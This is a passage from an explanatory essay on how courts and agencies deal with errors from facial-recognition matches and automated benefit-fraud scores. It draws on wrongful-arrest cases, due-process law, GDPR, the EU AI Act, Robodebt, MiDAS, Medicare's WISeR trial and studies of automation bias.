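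Such arrests seem to have been routine. Jager described accepting such matches as the department's custom and said he had made as many as hundreds of similar arrests. The lawsuit alleges that officers across the force made thousands. In January 2026 he testified that Killinger's arrest should never have happened, because a match needed corroboration and he had none. Biometric Update reported in October 2026 that a detective later compared footage of the two men, concluded that they were different people, and was then ordered not to write a report on her view that the arrest was wrongful. Killinger has settled with the casino, and his lawyers have asked the judge to find the city liable without a trial.

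Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research centre at New York University, put the number of known wrongful arrests over face matches at 16 or more in September 2026. The ACLU had counted 14 in April. The true number is probably higher, because people who were never told about a face match can't report it as the cause of their arrest. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) cites the Washington Post, which obtained records of more than 1,000 investigations in 15 states and found that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the software. The error rate can't be calculated from the 16 cases, because nobody knows how many arrests that began with a match were correct.

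### What counts as corroboration?

Almost everyone agrees in writing that a match is only an investigative lead. Clearview says so in a disclaimer attached to its results. Under a model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), face recognition "does not by itself establish probable cause". Florence had a similar policy when Kilmer sought his warrant. The policy did not prevent the arrest, but it helped Osorio in court, because Meredith treated it as a warning that the detective had received.

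Labelling a match "lead only" makes clear to an officer that it isn't enough, but doesn't specify what would be. Maryland passed a law on face recognition in 2024, but David Rocah of the ACLU of Maryland complains that the state still won't specify what further investigation police must do. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office in Florida defends its arrest of Jalil Richardson by saying that face recognition was only one factor, but additional factors help only if they are independent of the match. Richardson spent nearly three months in jail after an 85 per cent match linked him to the sale of a stolen car. According to his lawyer, he had been at work about 400 miles away, and he lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children, as TheGrio's *North Carolina man says AI misidentification led to wrongful arrest* (2026) reports.

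Kimberlee Williams's case shows how easily police can count a face-recognition match as two pieces of evidence. Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail in 2021 over bank frauds in Maryland. A member of a mailing list for police and private investigators had run a bank's photograph of the culprit through face-recognition software. The detective who sought the warrant claimed to have confirmed the result by comparing photographs. The ACLU objected that this verified nothing, because the software had picked Williams for her resemblance to the culprit (Davis Vanguard, *Woman Wrongly Jailed for Six Months Over Facial Recognition Error Seeks Apology*, 2026).

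Williams's criminal record also seemed to strengthen the case. The Spokesman-Review's *'That wasn't me'* reports that she had convictions for writing bad cheques and that an officer told her "It's very obvious it's you". A record for similar fraud is some evidence of guilt, but often weaker evidence than it appears. If police search a database of mugshots, every candidate, innocent or guilty, will have an arrest record.

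A witness, like the detective, can be misled by the matched man's resemblance to the culprit. The ACLU (2024) argued in a Michigan case that an identification based solely on a face search is inherently suggestive. Suppose, for illustration, that after the search there is a 10 per cent chance that the matched man is the culprit, and that a witness picks the real culprit from a line-up 80 per cent of the time. If she would pick an innocent man chosen at random only 5 per cent of the time, her choice raises the probability to 64 per cent. But if the matched man is innocent, he is in the line-up because he looks like the culprit, so she might well pick him half the time. Her choice would then raise the probability only to 15 per cent. Police can avoid some suggestion by hiding the search results from her, but they can't remove the resemblance.

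Evidence unrelated to faces can raise the probability that the matched man is the culprit much more. Suppose he lives in another state, and police learn that his phone was in the bank's town that afternoon. If 90 per cent of culprits and 1 per cent of innocent out-of-state matches would leave such a record, the probability rises from 10 per cent to about 91 per cent. A check is useful to an officer if it would probably have come out differently had the software picked the wrong man. Fingerprints on the cheque, bank records and a tattoo meet this standard, but another look at the photograph mostly does not.

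Osorio and Richardson were reportedly at work in other states, and Robert Dillon, the Florida crabber, lived hundreds of miles from the restaurant. A detective might worry that asking questions will prompt a suspect to run. That can be a good reason to act fast after a violent crime, but Osorio was arrested more than four months after a failed attempt to cash a cheque.

### A stronger match in Cleveland

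Police relied on much more than a facial recognition match in *State v. Tolbert*, a murder case in Cleveland, Ohio. In February 2024 a street camera recorded a man shooting another in the back, but the footage was too poor for anyone to recognise the gunman. Detectives saw him head back towards a building at 403 East 152nd Street. Six days later, on a live feed, they spotted a man with a similar build, hairstyle, clothes and walk leaving the area of that building, and followed him on camera to a shop. They sent stills from the shop's video to a regional intelligence centre, which ran them through Clearview. The search returned eight photographs, two of them of Qeyeon Tolbert, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025). Detectives then learned that Tolbert was on parole at 403 East 152nd Street, Apartment 1.

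The detective's affidavit for a search warrant attributed the identification to the intelligence centre and did not mention the software, the other candidates or Clearview's disclaimer. Officers searched the flat and found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit. The trial judge suppressed the evidence, so prosecutors couldn't use it, and compared the match to an anonymous informant's tip.

An appeals court reversed that decision in September 2025. Calabrese (2025), in *State v. Tolbert*, explained that a court may throw out evidence for a misleading affidavit only if the officer deliberately or recklessly included something false or left something out, and the rest of the affidavit would fail to establish probable cause. The appeals court sent the case back because the trial judge hadn't ruled on the first condition, not because it thought the match was good enough. By April 2026 the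 prosecution was appealing against suppression for a second time.

The ACLU argues in its brief for that appeal that the affidavit contained no independent confirmation. That seems wrong if Tolbert was registered at that address. Clearview searches tens of billions of images from across the internet, so a random lookalike would almost certainly live somewhere else. The address is therefore strong evidence that the man in the shop was Tolbert. It doesn't show that the man in the shop was the gunman. For that, the police had only his build, hair, clothes and walk, and the building. Tolbert's lawyers also dispute the address. They argued that a police database didn't list the flat as his parole address, and that video from the night of the murder showed the suspect going in and out of a different building.

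Clearview's disclaimer is a weaker argument for the defence. It bars the use of results in "any court filing", and the trial court later treated the warrant application as one. But judges may issue warrants on hearsay and other material that a jury would never hear, so a company's terms don't determine what counts towards probable cause. The detective should still have disclosed the disclaimer, because a judge can't weigh a facial recognition match without knowing that the identification came from one. He could have done so and still made a respectable case for the search.

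### Could a match earn the standing of a drug dog?

American courts already let police rely on drug-detection dogs, which can't explain their alerts. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), an officer searched a pickup truck because his dog had signalled drugs at the door handle. He found ingredients for methamphetamine, but none of the drugs the dog was trained to detect. Florida's supreme court had required the police to produce records of how often the dog had been right in the field. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. It held that if a genuine organisation has certified a dog after testing it in controlled conditions, a court can presume that the dog's alert gives probable cause to search, unless the defendant produces evidence that it doesn't.

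A face-recognition system with good test results could have similar standing. Software is easier to test than a dog, and laboratories have tested many face-recognition algorithms on large sets of photographs. A rule that no match could ever suffice, however well the system had been tested, would be hard to reconcile with *Harris*. It would also be odd to give less weight to a system that named the right person 95 times in 100 than to an eyewitness who only glimpsed a stranger's face.

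The test would have to resemble how police use face recognition, though. A dog sniffs one vehicle, usually after an officer has some reason to stop it, while a face search looks for the best resemblance among millions or billions of people, most of whom nobody suspected. A human then picks a name from the list the software returns, so the test would have to include that choice. It should also use blurry stills from shop cameras and include many searches in which the culprit isn't in the database. The only figure from police work in the ACLU's brief is a former Detroit police chief's 2020 estimate that police who relied on the technology alone would get the wrong person 96 per cent of the time. The estimate is old and rough, but if it was even close to right, laboratory accuracy was a poor guide to the accuracy of Detroit's searches.

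The Supreme Court discounted the field records of drug-sniffing dogs because a dog that signals where nobody finds drugs may have smelled drugs that were there earlier, so an apparent mistake may not be one. Face matches don't have this ambiguity. If the matched man was in Nebraska when the crime happened, the match was wrong. Police forces could therefore learn a great deal by recording the outcome of every match they followed up, and a court would have good grounds to ask for those records.

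Even then, *Harris* concerns searching a vehicle, which takes minutes at the roadside and usually shows at once whether the dog was right. An arrest on a warrant from a distant jurisdiction can take months to undo. A match from a well-tested system might reasonably justify a search for the stolen money, and the result could then justify an arrest or rule one out. A certificate would not have helped Jager either, because contrary evidence overrides the presumption, and Killinger was carrying such evidence in his wallet.

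### At trial, the match often disappears

Prosecutors rarely need to show a jury the match. In Tolbert's case they told the court that they didn't intend to, so the judge never held a hearing on whether the method was scientifically reliable. Leaving it out is harmless if the match only led police to better evidence, such as a fingerprint, but dangerous if the case relies on a witness who picked the matched photograph, because the jury will hear a confident identification without learning that software had selected the defendant for his resemblance to the culprit. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* warns that defence lawyers can't properly contest probable cause, or an officer's credibility, if they never find out about the software. A New Jersey appeals court addressed part of this problem in *State v. Arteaga* in 2023 by ruling that a defendant was entitled to details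 of the face search that had identified him.

In American federal courts, a party calling an expert witness must show under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence that the testimony is more likely than not based on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. A party that submits an AI output at trial without an expert might not have to meet that test. A proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by requiring the output to satisfy Rule 702 whenever the same conclusion from a human witness would have to. The proposed rule would exempt simple scientific instruments.

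The federal judiciary published proposed Rule 707 in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The rule couldn't take effect before December 2027, because a new evidence rule has to pass two committees, then the Judicial Conference, and then the Supreme Court, after which Congress has a chance to block it.

Under the rule, prosecutors would have to defend the whole process behind a face match, including the quality of the image and the choice of candidate. That would be an improvement on a printout with a percentage. Some critics fear the rule will instead encourage lawyers to replace experts with software, because it spells out how to get machine evidence admitted without an expert. Judges can already choose to be strict. In 2024, a Washington state court refused in *State v. Puloka* to let a murder defendant show the jury a phone video sharpened by AI software, because forensic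 video specialists hadn't accepted the method.

A match can be admissible without being enough to convict. A face match from a large search is much weaker evidence than the DNA match reported in Martell Chubbs's case, so a jury with no other evidence would have good reason to doubt the defendant's guilt. The defendant could challenge the match by showing that he was elsewhere or that the image was too poor to use, but a jury shouldn't convict him just because he lacks an alibi, since many innocent people lack one.

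Rule 707 wouldn't have helped Osorio, Lipps or Killinger, because the federal rules of evidence don't apply to warrants or grand juries, and none of the three went to trial. Most American defendants plead guilty instead of going to trial. Lipps faced charges carrying up to ten years in prison, with bond set at $100,000. Someone in that position might plead guilty if offered immediate release in return, and then no court would test the match.

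## What must happen before a benefit is cut or a penalty imposed?

Detectives must convince a judge to get an arrest warrant, even if the judge hears only their side, but a benefits agency can often stop a tenant's rent money without asking anyone outside the agency. The woman with the new bank account therefore depends on administrative law, which sets procedures that the agency must follow first. Good procedures also improve the evidence by bringing in facts that the model never had.

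The strictest American rule comes from *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City stopped people's welfare payments once a caseworker and a supervisor agreed that they were ineligible. Recipients had seven days to ask a more senior official for a review and could send a written statement, but they could appear in person only after the payments had stopped. The Supreme Court held that the city had to hold the hearing before it stopped the payments. Someone on welfare usually has nothing else to live on, so a person wrongly cut off may be too busy finding food to fight the decision.

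Under *Goldberg*, the agency must tell the recipient its reasons in advance, so the woman would know to bring a letter from her landlord and not just her bank statements. She can speak, present evidence and question witnesses against her. She can't question a model, so the agency would need someone who could explain what the score relied on and how often similar scores had been wrong. The person who decides must not have made the original decision, must rely only on the law and the evidence from the hearing, and must give reasons. These rules stop an official from relying on a score that nobody discussed at the hearing. The Court required an oral hearing partly because many recipients couldn't write well and it is hard to judge from written submissions whether someone is telling the truth.

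Justice Hugo Black, dissenting in *Goldberg*, predicted that if removing people from the rolls became expensive, agencies would investigate applicants for longer before paying them. *Goldberg* protects people who already receive a benefit, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether applicants have the same right. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece, describes Robert Austin, who was living in his car in El Paso with his young daughter just before Christmas 2022. They qualified for food stamps, emergency cash and health cover for her, but Texas's automated eligibility system refused them, and nobody he reached by phone could explain why.

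### How much is a hearing worth?

The Court retreated in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A state agency had concluded from medical reports that George Eldridge was no longer disabled. It wrote to him, he replied in writing, and his disability payments stopped. The Court held that he had no right to a hearing beforehand and told judges to weigh three factors:

1. how much the person stands to lose;
2. how likely the existing procedure is to make a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help;
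3. what the safeguard would cost the government.

Although a final decision took more than a year, the Court accepted that disability benefits don't depend on poverty, that medical reports leave less room for disputes about honesty, and that Eldridge would get the missed payments if he won. The dissent pointed out that his family had meanwhile lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that he, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed.

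The three factors resemble the threshold formula. If a gate prevents *d* wrongful suspensions that would each do harm *C*, and costs *G* in total, it is worth having when *dC* > *G*. Suppose the benefits agency flags 100 tenants who each get £150 a week, and gives them three weeks to reply before it suspends anyone. Reading the replies costs £40 a case, and the notice prevents nine in ten wrongful suspensions.

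| | 27 of 100 flags correct | 90 of 100 flags correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful suspensions prevented | 66 | 9 |
| Staff cost | £4,000 | £4,000 |
| Paid to fraudsters during the three weeks | £12,150 | £40,500 |
| Cost per wrongful suspension prevented | about £245 | about £4,940 |

With the poor model, giving notice costs little for each honest tenant spared. With the good model it is expensive, though the cost falls to about £2,700 per honest tenant spared if the agency later recovers half the money paid to fraudsters. The agency might then do better to suspend quickly and offer an emergency rent payment. A more accurate model therefore weakens the argument for a hearing, even though the ten honest tenants it flags are still honest and will find it harder to be believed. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in 1976 that the *Mathews* test counts accuracy and cost but leaves out the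 dignity of being heard.

The second factor also requires an error rate, and the parties in *Mathews* disagreed about which one to use. The reversal rate was 58.6 per cent among decisions that people appealed all the way to a hearing and 3.3 per cent among all decisions. Neither is the true error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but some people with valid cases give up.

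The woman's case is closer to *Goldberg* than to *Mathews*. She needs the money for rent, the agency has to decide whether she is telling the truth about her tenancy, and it can easily ask for the agreement. A letter and a phone call to the landlord might be enough before a suspension. A fraud penalty should require a proper hearing, because the agency must also establish that any false statement was deliberate.

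### Checking a match before acting on it

In 1988 Congress limited how agencies could act on a simpler kind of computer evidence. American agencies had begun comparing their databases to find people who claimed benefits while holding undeclared jobs or savings. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act bars an agency from suspending, reducing or ending someone's payments because of such a match until it has independently verified the information. The agency must also tell the person what it found and how to contest it, then allow 30 days for a reply unless the benefit programme has its own deadline.

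If a data match finds money linked to a person, the agency must check before it acts how much there is, when the person had it, and whether they could use it, since it might belong to an elderly parent. HMRC would have broken a rule like this when it suspended Child Benefit before the families had any chance to reply.

The Act has two sensible exceptions. A board within the agency may waive verification for certain records of benefits paid if it has high confidence in their accuracy. The agency may also act at once if waiting would threaten public health or safety, but an ordinary overpayment does not meet that test.

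But the Act covers matches that involve federal records, so a state that compares its own wage records with its own benefit claims is generally outside it. A risk score that a model computes from one agency's files isn't a match either. If the Act were extended to scores, the duty to verify would have to cover the conclusion as well as the data, because the facts behind a score can all be true without establishing fraud. An official could verify that the woman's account is new and that three other people share her address, and still not know whether she committed fraud.

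The Contrarian argues that agencies already obey these rules in form only, sending notices whose "reason" is a code that nobody can contest. The rules constrain agencies mainly when someone sues, and very poor people seldom can.

### When does a score count as a decision?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based *solely* on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that have the person's explicit consent, or that national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

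In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself a decision based "solely" on automated processing if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-rating company, which calculates the probability that a consumer will repay a loan. After a lender turned down an applicant, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA declined to give details and argued that it only supplied a number, while the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. If the Court of Justice had accepted SCHUFA's argument, neither company would have had to explain the score, because SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision and the lender didn't know how the score was calculated.

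The judgment doesn't define "strongly". An agency's staff might suspend 95 of every 100 people the model flags because they rely strongly on it, or because they check each case carefully and the model is usually right. A regulator would have to find out whether staff had looked at anything besides the model's output.

In February 2025 the Court added that people are entitled to an explanation they can understand. A phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that providing a complex formula would not be enough, but that showing how different data would have changed the result might be. If the agency told the woman that her score would have been 30 per cent without the shared address, she would know what to explain.

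Article 22 offers less than *Goldberg* in one important respect. It doesn't generally require the human intervention to happen before the money stops.

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now let software alone make significant decisions on most of the legal grounds for processing personal data, provided they offer safeguards such as human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as the health records that often appear in disability claims. The safeguards don't apply if a human is meaningfully involved in the decision. A caseworker who reads the file and then follows the score probably meets that test, but a clerk who approves everything unread shouldn't.

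In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22, the EU's rule. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, the change would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported in March that a draft compromise between EU governments appeared to drop the proposed change.

### Two people for every match

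The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias and override their outputs. For remote biometric identification, such as picking faces out of a crowd, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

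If one reviewer wrongly confirms 20 per cent of false matches, two reviewers who err independently will both confirm only 4 per cent. But the same resemblance may mislead both, as in the line-ups that follow a face search, so it would be better for the second reviewer to check something else, such as where the matched man was that day. If EU or national lawmakers consider the two-reviewer requirement disproportionate, they can also exempt police, border and asylum authorities, whose mistakes can lead to someone being detained.

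These obligations do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly beforehand. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics and access to essential services. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until August 2028. Until the obligations apply, someone who loses a benefit in the EU has to rely on the GDPR and national law.

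The AI Act would only partly replace those anyway. Karanicolas argues that regulating by risk works better for structural harms that officials can predict and count than for wrongs to individuals. An agency could do every assessment correctly and still be unable to give the woman a good answer.

### Three failures

Michigan's MiDAS system compared what unemployed people reported with what their employers reported. When the two differed, it sent the person multiple-choice questions, often to an online account they no longer checked. If the person didn't answer within ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud without any employee reviewing the case. The state then demanded the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

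The Contrarian reports that 93 per cent of MiDAS's flags were wrong. That figure is the share the state reversed when it reviewed 22,427 fully automated fraud findings. A later count of about 40,000 such findings put the share at 85 per cent. Of about 22,600 findings in which staff had some part, 44 per cent were wrong, which is lower but still far too high for accusations of fraud. Some of the people wrongly accused of lying may have been overpaid by mistake. The agency stopped letting MiDAS decide alone in 2015, legislators reduced the penalties in 2017, and in 2022 Michigan's supreme court ruled that victims could sue the state for damages.

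Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year. Simple arithmetic shows why this was a mistake. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 between July, when the Australian tax year begins, and December, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging gives her A$500 in every fortnight, including those when she truthfully reported earning nothing, so she appears to have hidden income and to owe a debt.

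Officials had previously investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year, often by asking employers for pay records. The new system sent up to 20,000 letters a week and left recipients to find their own payslips, sometimes from years earlier. If they didn't, the system used the average as evidence. The letters gave some notice, but they shifted the burden of proof to recipients, who had often thrown their payslips away.

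The government claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people on this basis and collected A$751 million of it. In 2019 it conceded in court that an average couldn't establish that a person owed a debt, and it later repaid what it had collected. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and recommended a legal framework for automated decisions. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

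MiDAS and Robodebt did this damage mainly by applying rules that people had written, and an official who read those rules could have seen what was wrong. A machine-learning model learns patterns from past cases, so there may be no single faulty rule to find, and an agency has to test the model's results. Verifying each case before acting would catch many errors from either kind of system.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a machine learning model from 2013 to score applications for support, and staff checked those with the highest scores. One of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. But the model only helped to choose which families to check, and it was a repayment rule that ruined them. The rule required parents who had made a small error, such as failing to document part of their own contribution, to repay the whole year's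 support, often tens of thousands of euros.

The families had a right to appeal, but the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. A hearing can establish that a mother forgot a €200 payment, but that doesn't help her if she still loses €20,000 under the law. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. It promised victims at least €30,000 each, and the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data. The government has set up a public register of algorithms used by Dutch authorities.

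### A bank deposit in South Africa

South Africa's courts are still deciding whether an automated check can conclusively determine who is poor. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month (about US$23) to working-age adults with little or no income. People must apply online, and software then searches government databases and checks their bank accounts for deposits. Deposits of more than R624 a month disqualify them. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley writes on allAfrica that regulations in 2022 treated many of the automated results as definitive. The number of recipients had fallen from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million by that year.

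A deposit may be accurately recorded and still not be income. In Daily Maverick, two lawyers whose centre represented a research group in the case give the example of an unemployed man who collects money from relatives for his aunt's funeral. The software counts the money as his income, and he gets no chance to explain before the refusal. The American matching law would have required an official to ask whether he could use the money himself.

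In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria declared these checks and the online-only application unlawful. He found that the authorities had stayed within budget by "reducing the uptake of deserving and qualifying people", as Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026) reports. The government defends the checks as due diligence against paying the wrong people. According to the Institute for Economic Justice, which helped bring the case, the Treasury also argues that the country can't afford to comply (SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal*).

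The government appealed. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment, and three months later ministers were still waiting for the ruling before deciding on a permanent income policy (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). About 8 million people now receive the grant, while the government has estimated that as many as 18.3 million could qualify.

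The groups that brought the case put the rate of wrongful exclusion by the databases at 33 per cent and the share of appeals rejected at 99 per cent (allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). These figures come from only one side, but if about a third of refusals are wrong, far more than one in a hundred appeals should succeed when the process works. The High Court attributed the low success rate to the appeal repeating the same checks.

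The Treasury's argument deserves an answer, since no government can pay everyone whatever they need. But if money is short, Parliament can openly choose to pay a smaller grant or limit it to a narrower group. A bad check saves money without anyone having to defend a policy, by turning away people who happened to receive a deposit that month.

### Asking a contractor's permission

In January 2026, Medicare, the US federal health insurance for older and some disabled people, began a six-year trial called WISeR in six states. For certain procedures, such as steroid injections for back pain, doctors can either ask a private company for approval first or have it review the claim before Medicare pays. The companies use AI to assess requests, and a licensed clinician must review every refusal.

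The contractors that normally process Medicare claims still issue the formal denials, but they must follow the companies' decisions. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a ruling by Congress's watchdog, concluded that the scheme "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies. Like the Court of Justice in the SCHUFA case, GAO asked whose output settled the matter. Its legal conclusion was only that the government should have submitted the scheme to Congress before starting it.

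The companies earn a share of the money that Medicare saves when they refuse a request. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, lists several protections against excessive refusals in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, at the company's expense. The company can earn only one payment per patient for each service, and loses it if the refusal is overturned. Audits can also reduce its pay, but poor quality scores cut payments by only 5 to 10 per cent, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing (EFF).

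So a wrongful refusal is profitable only if the doctor and the patient give up challenging it. This gives the companies a reason to refuse accurately, but also to make refusals tiring to challenge. If doctors successfully challenged seven in ten wrongful refusals, the company would still profit from the other three.

The trial started badly. EFF found that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months and that one request went unanswered for 83 days, although companies are supposed to reply within three. The company for Ohio wasn't ready and planned to approve every request automatically until its software worked. In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, Hanson cites a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, where procedures that used to take about two weeks were waiting four to eight weeks for approval alone. Some companies blamed a rushed launch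 and told the government that they had fixed most of the problems.

We can't tell from the number of refusals how many were wrong, because nobody has published how many of the requests met Medicare's rules. Neprash and Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country and found that steroid injections for back pain fell by 15.0 per cent and the other targeted services by 19.5 per cent. Neprash said the researchers couldn't yet tell "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary" (HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026)).

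Medicare does have a reason to review care before paying for it. The targeted services cost it $12.3 billion in 2024, including $10.3 billion for skin substitutes used on wounds. The average price of a skin substitute rose from about $2,300 to $21,200 in five years, according to figures from the health-policy group KFF in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Under the *Mathews* factors, a few days' delay for a $21,200 product with a record of suspicious billing is easy to defend, but making someone in severe pain wait weeks for a routine injection is much harder to defend. A single scheme can treat the two cases differently.

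In July, senators voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The law funding the government expires on 11 December 2026, and opponents hope to use its replacement to stop the trial.

### Who pays for the delay?

Every check takes time. If the agency keeps paying the woman while it checks, taxpayers fund those payments. A new applicant, or a patient who needs approval, waits without the benefit. *Goldberg* and the matching law place the burden of delay on the government because they protect people who are already being paid. WISeR and the South African grant place it on people who are still asking, as Justice Black feared. An agency could reduce that burden by paying applicants a basic amount until it decides, and recovering the money from those who turn out to be ineligible.

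Staff are the other large expense. To check all 20,000 cases a week properly, at three hours each, Australia would have needed about 1,600 full-time employees. But the government claimed an average of about A$4,070 per person, far more than three hours of an official's time would cost. With fewer staff, it could have sent fewer letters. Requiring proper checks limits how many people an agency can accuse. That can make a savings target harder to meet, but it gives the agency a good reason to start with its strongest cases.

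Fraud that continues during a check also causes real losses, especially when an organised group is making hundreds of false claims and will disappear with the money. The agency can hold an unusually large payment while still paying ordinary rent money. It can also start with its own records, as HMRC should have done, since checking them alerts nobody.

Delaying a penalty, unlike delaying a benefit cut, does not allow further fraud. Once the agency has stopped the payments, it can spend a month on a hearing and impose the same penalty afterwards. Michigan therefore gained almost nothing by letting MiDAS find people guilty of fraud when they did not respond within ten days.

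## Do human review and appeal catch the errors?

Even when employees had some part in Michigan's fraud findings, 44 per cent of those findings were wrong. To improve on a model, a reviewer has to distinguish its correct flags from its wrong ones, which usually takes evidence the model didn't have.

Suppose a benefits agency's model flags 1,000 claims, 250 of which are fraudulent. One reviewer reads tenancy agreements and phones landlords, and confirms 90 per cent of the correct flags and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. A second reviewer confirms every flag. A third is too busy to read the files and confirms 37.5 per cent of the flags at random.

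| Reviewer | Correct flags confirmed | Wrong flags confirmed | Share of confirmed flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks separate evidence | 225 | 150 | 60% |
| Confirms everything | 250 | 750 | 25% |
| Confirms at random | 94 | 281 | 25% |

The first reviewer does much better than the others, but 150 of the 375 people whose flags she confirms are honest, which is far too many for a fraud penalty. Review multiplies the odds that a flag is correct by the share of frauds the reviewer confirms divided by the share of honest claims she confirms. Her ratio is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, which raises the odds from 1 to 3 to 1.5 to 1. For nine in ten confirmed flags to be correct, the ratio would have to be 27. A reviewer who still confirmed 90 per cent of the frauds could confirm only about 3 per cent of the honest claims.

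The first and third reviewers both reject 625 flags, so counting rejections cannot distinguish them. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a study of six state and county systems, judges whether human oversight is nominal by how often reviewers reject the algorithm's recommendations. That test would catch the second reviewer but not the third, and it could be unfair to a careful reviewer who rarely rejects a recommendation because the model is nearly always right.

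Staff time also limits what review can do. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI checks on American food benefits. It assumes that 80 per cent of flags point to a real payment error and that staff correct 80 per cent of the real errors they look at, so 100 checked flags lead to 64 corrections. An agency would have to measure both figures itself. In the simulation, staff can run out of time before they reach every flag. If unread flags take effect anyway, review protects only the people whose files staff have checked.

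### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers first studied it in aviation. One good way to measure it is to record people's own judgement before they see the machine's advice, then count how often wrong advice makes them abandon a correct answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) takes this method from a review by Goddard and colleagues.

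*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so a real product with fewer errors might cause fewer mistakes.

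Doctors who know the weaknesses of language models still make mistakes by following their advice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six invented patients. They could choose whether to use ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Those given the errors scored 73.3 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. These averages cover all six cases, so the drop on the three with errors was probably about twice as large.

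Warning reviewers about specific cases seems to help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked through six similar cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other. Because the same physicians saw both aids, the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the traffic light, but a benefits agency could try both cheaply.

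Reviewers catch some kinds of error much more easily than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from companies' emissions tables. The workers caught 82 per cent of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, but only 31 per cent of those that required understanding the rules for what counted. A caseworker may likewise notice a wrong date of birth but miss that a shared address is poor evidence of fraud.

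The same experiment tested two easy remedies. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no difference, though it was only 75 pence. Requiring workers to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion led them to reject fewer suggestions, good and bad, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. But if an agency's staff must write a paragraph to clear someone but only click once to confirm a flag, the agency should expect more false positives to get through. Workers who were sceptical of AI before the experiment caught more errors.

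Results from online workers paid about £2 may not apply to trained officials. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used people with no knowledge of the task or stake in it. Experts doing something close to their own jobs showed much weaker effects or none. The mammogram readers were experts too, so expertise doesn't always prevent automation bias, but it would be wrong to assume caseworkers follow every score.

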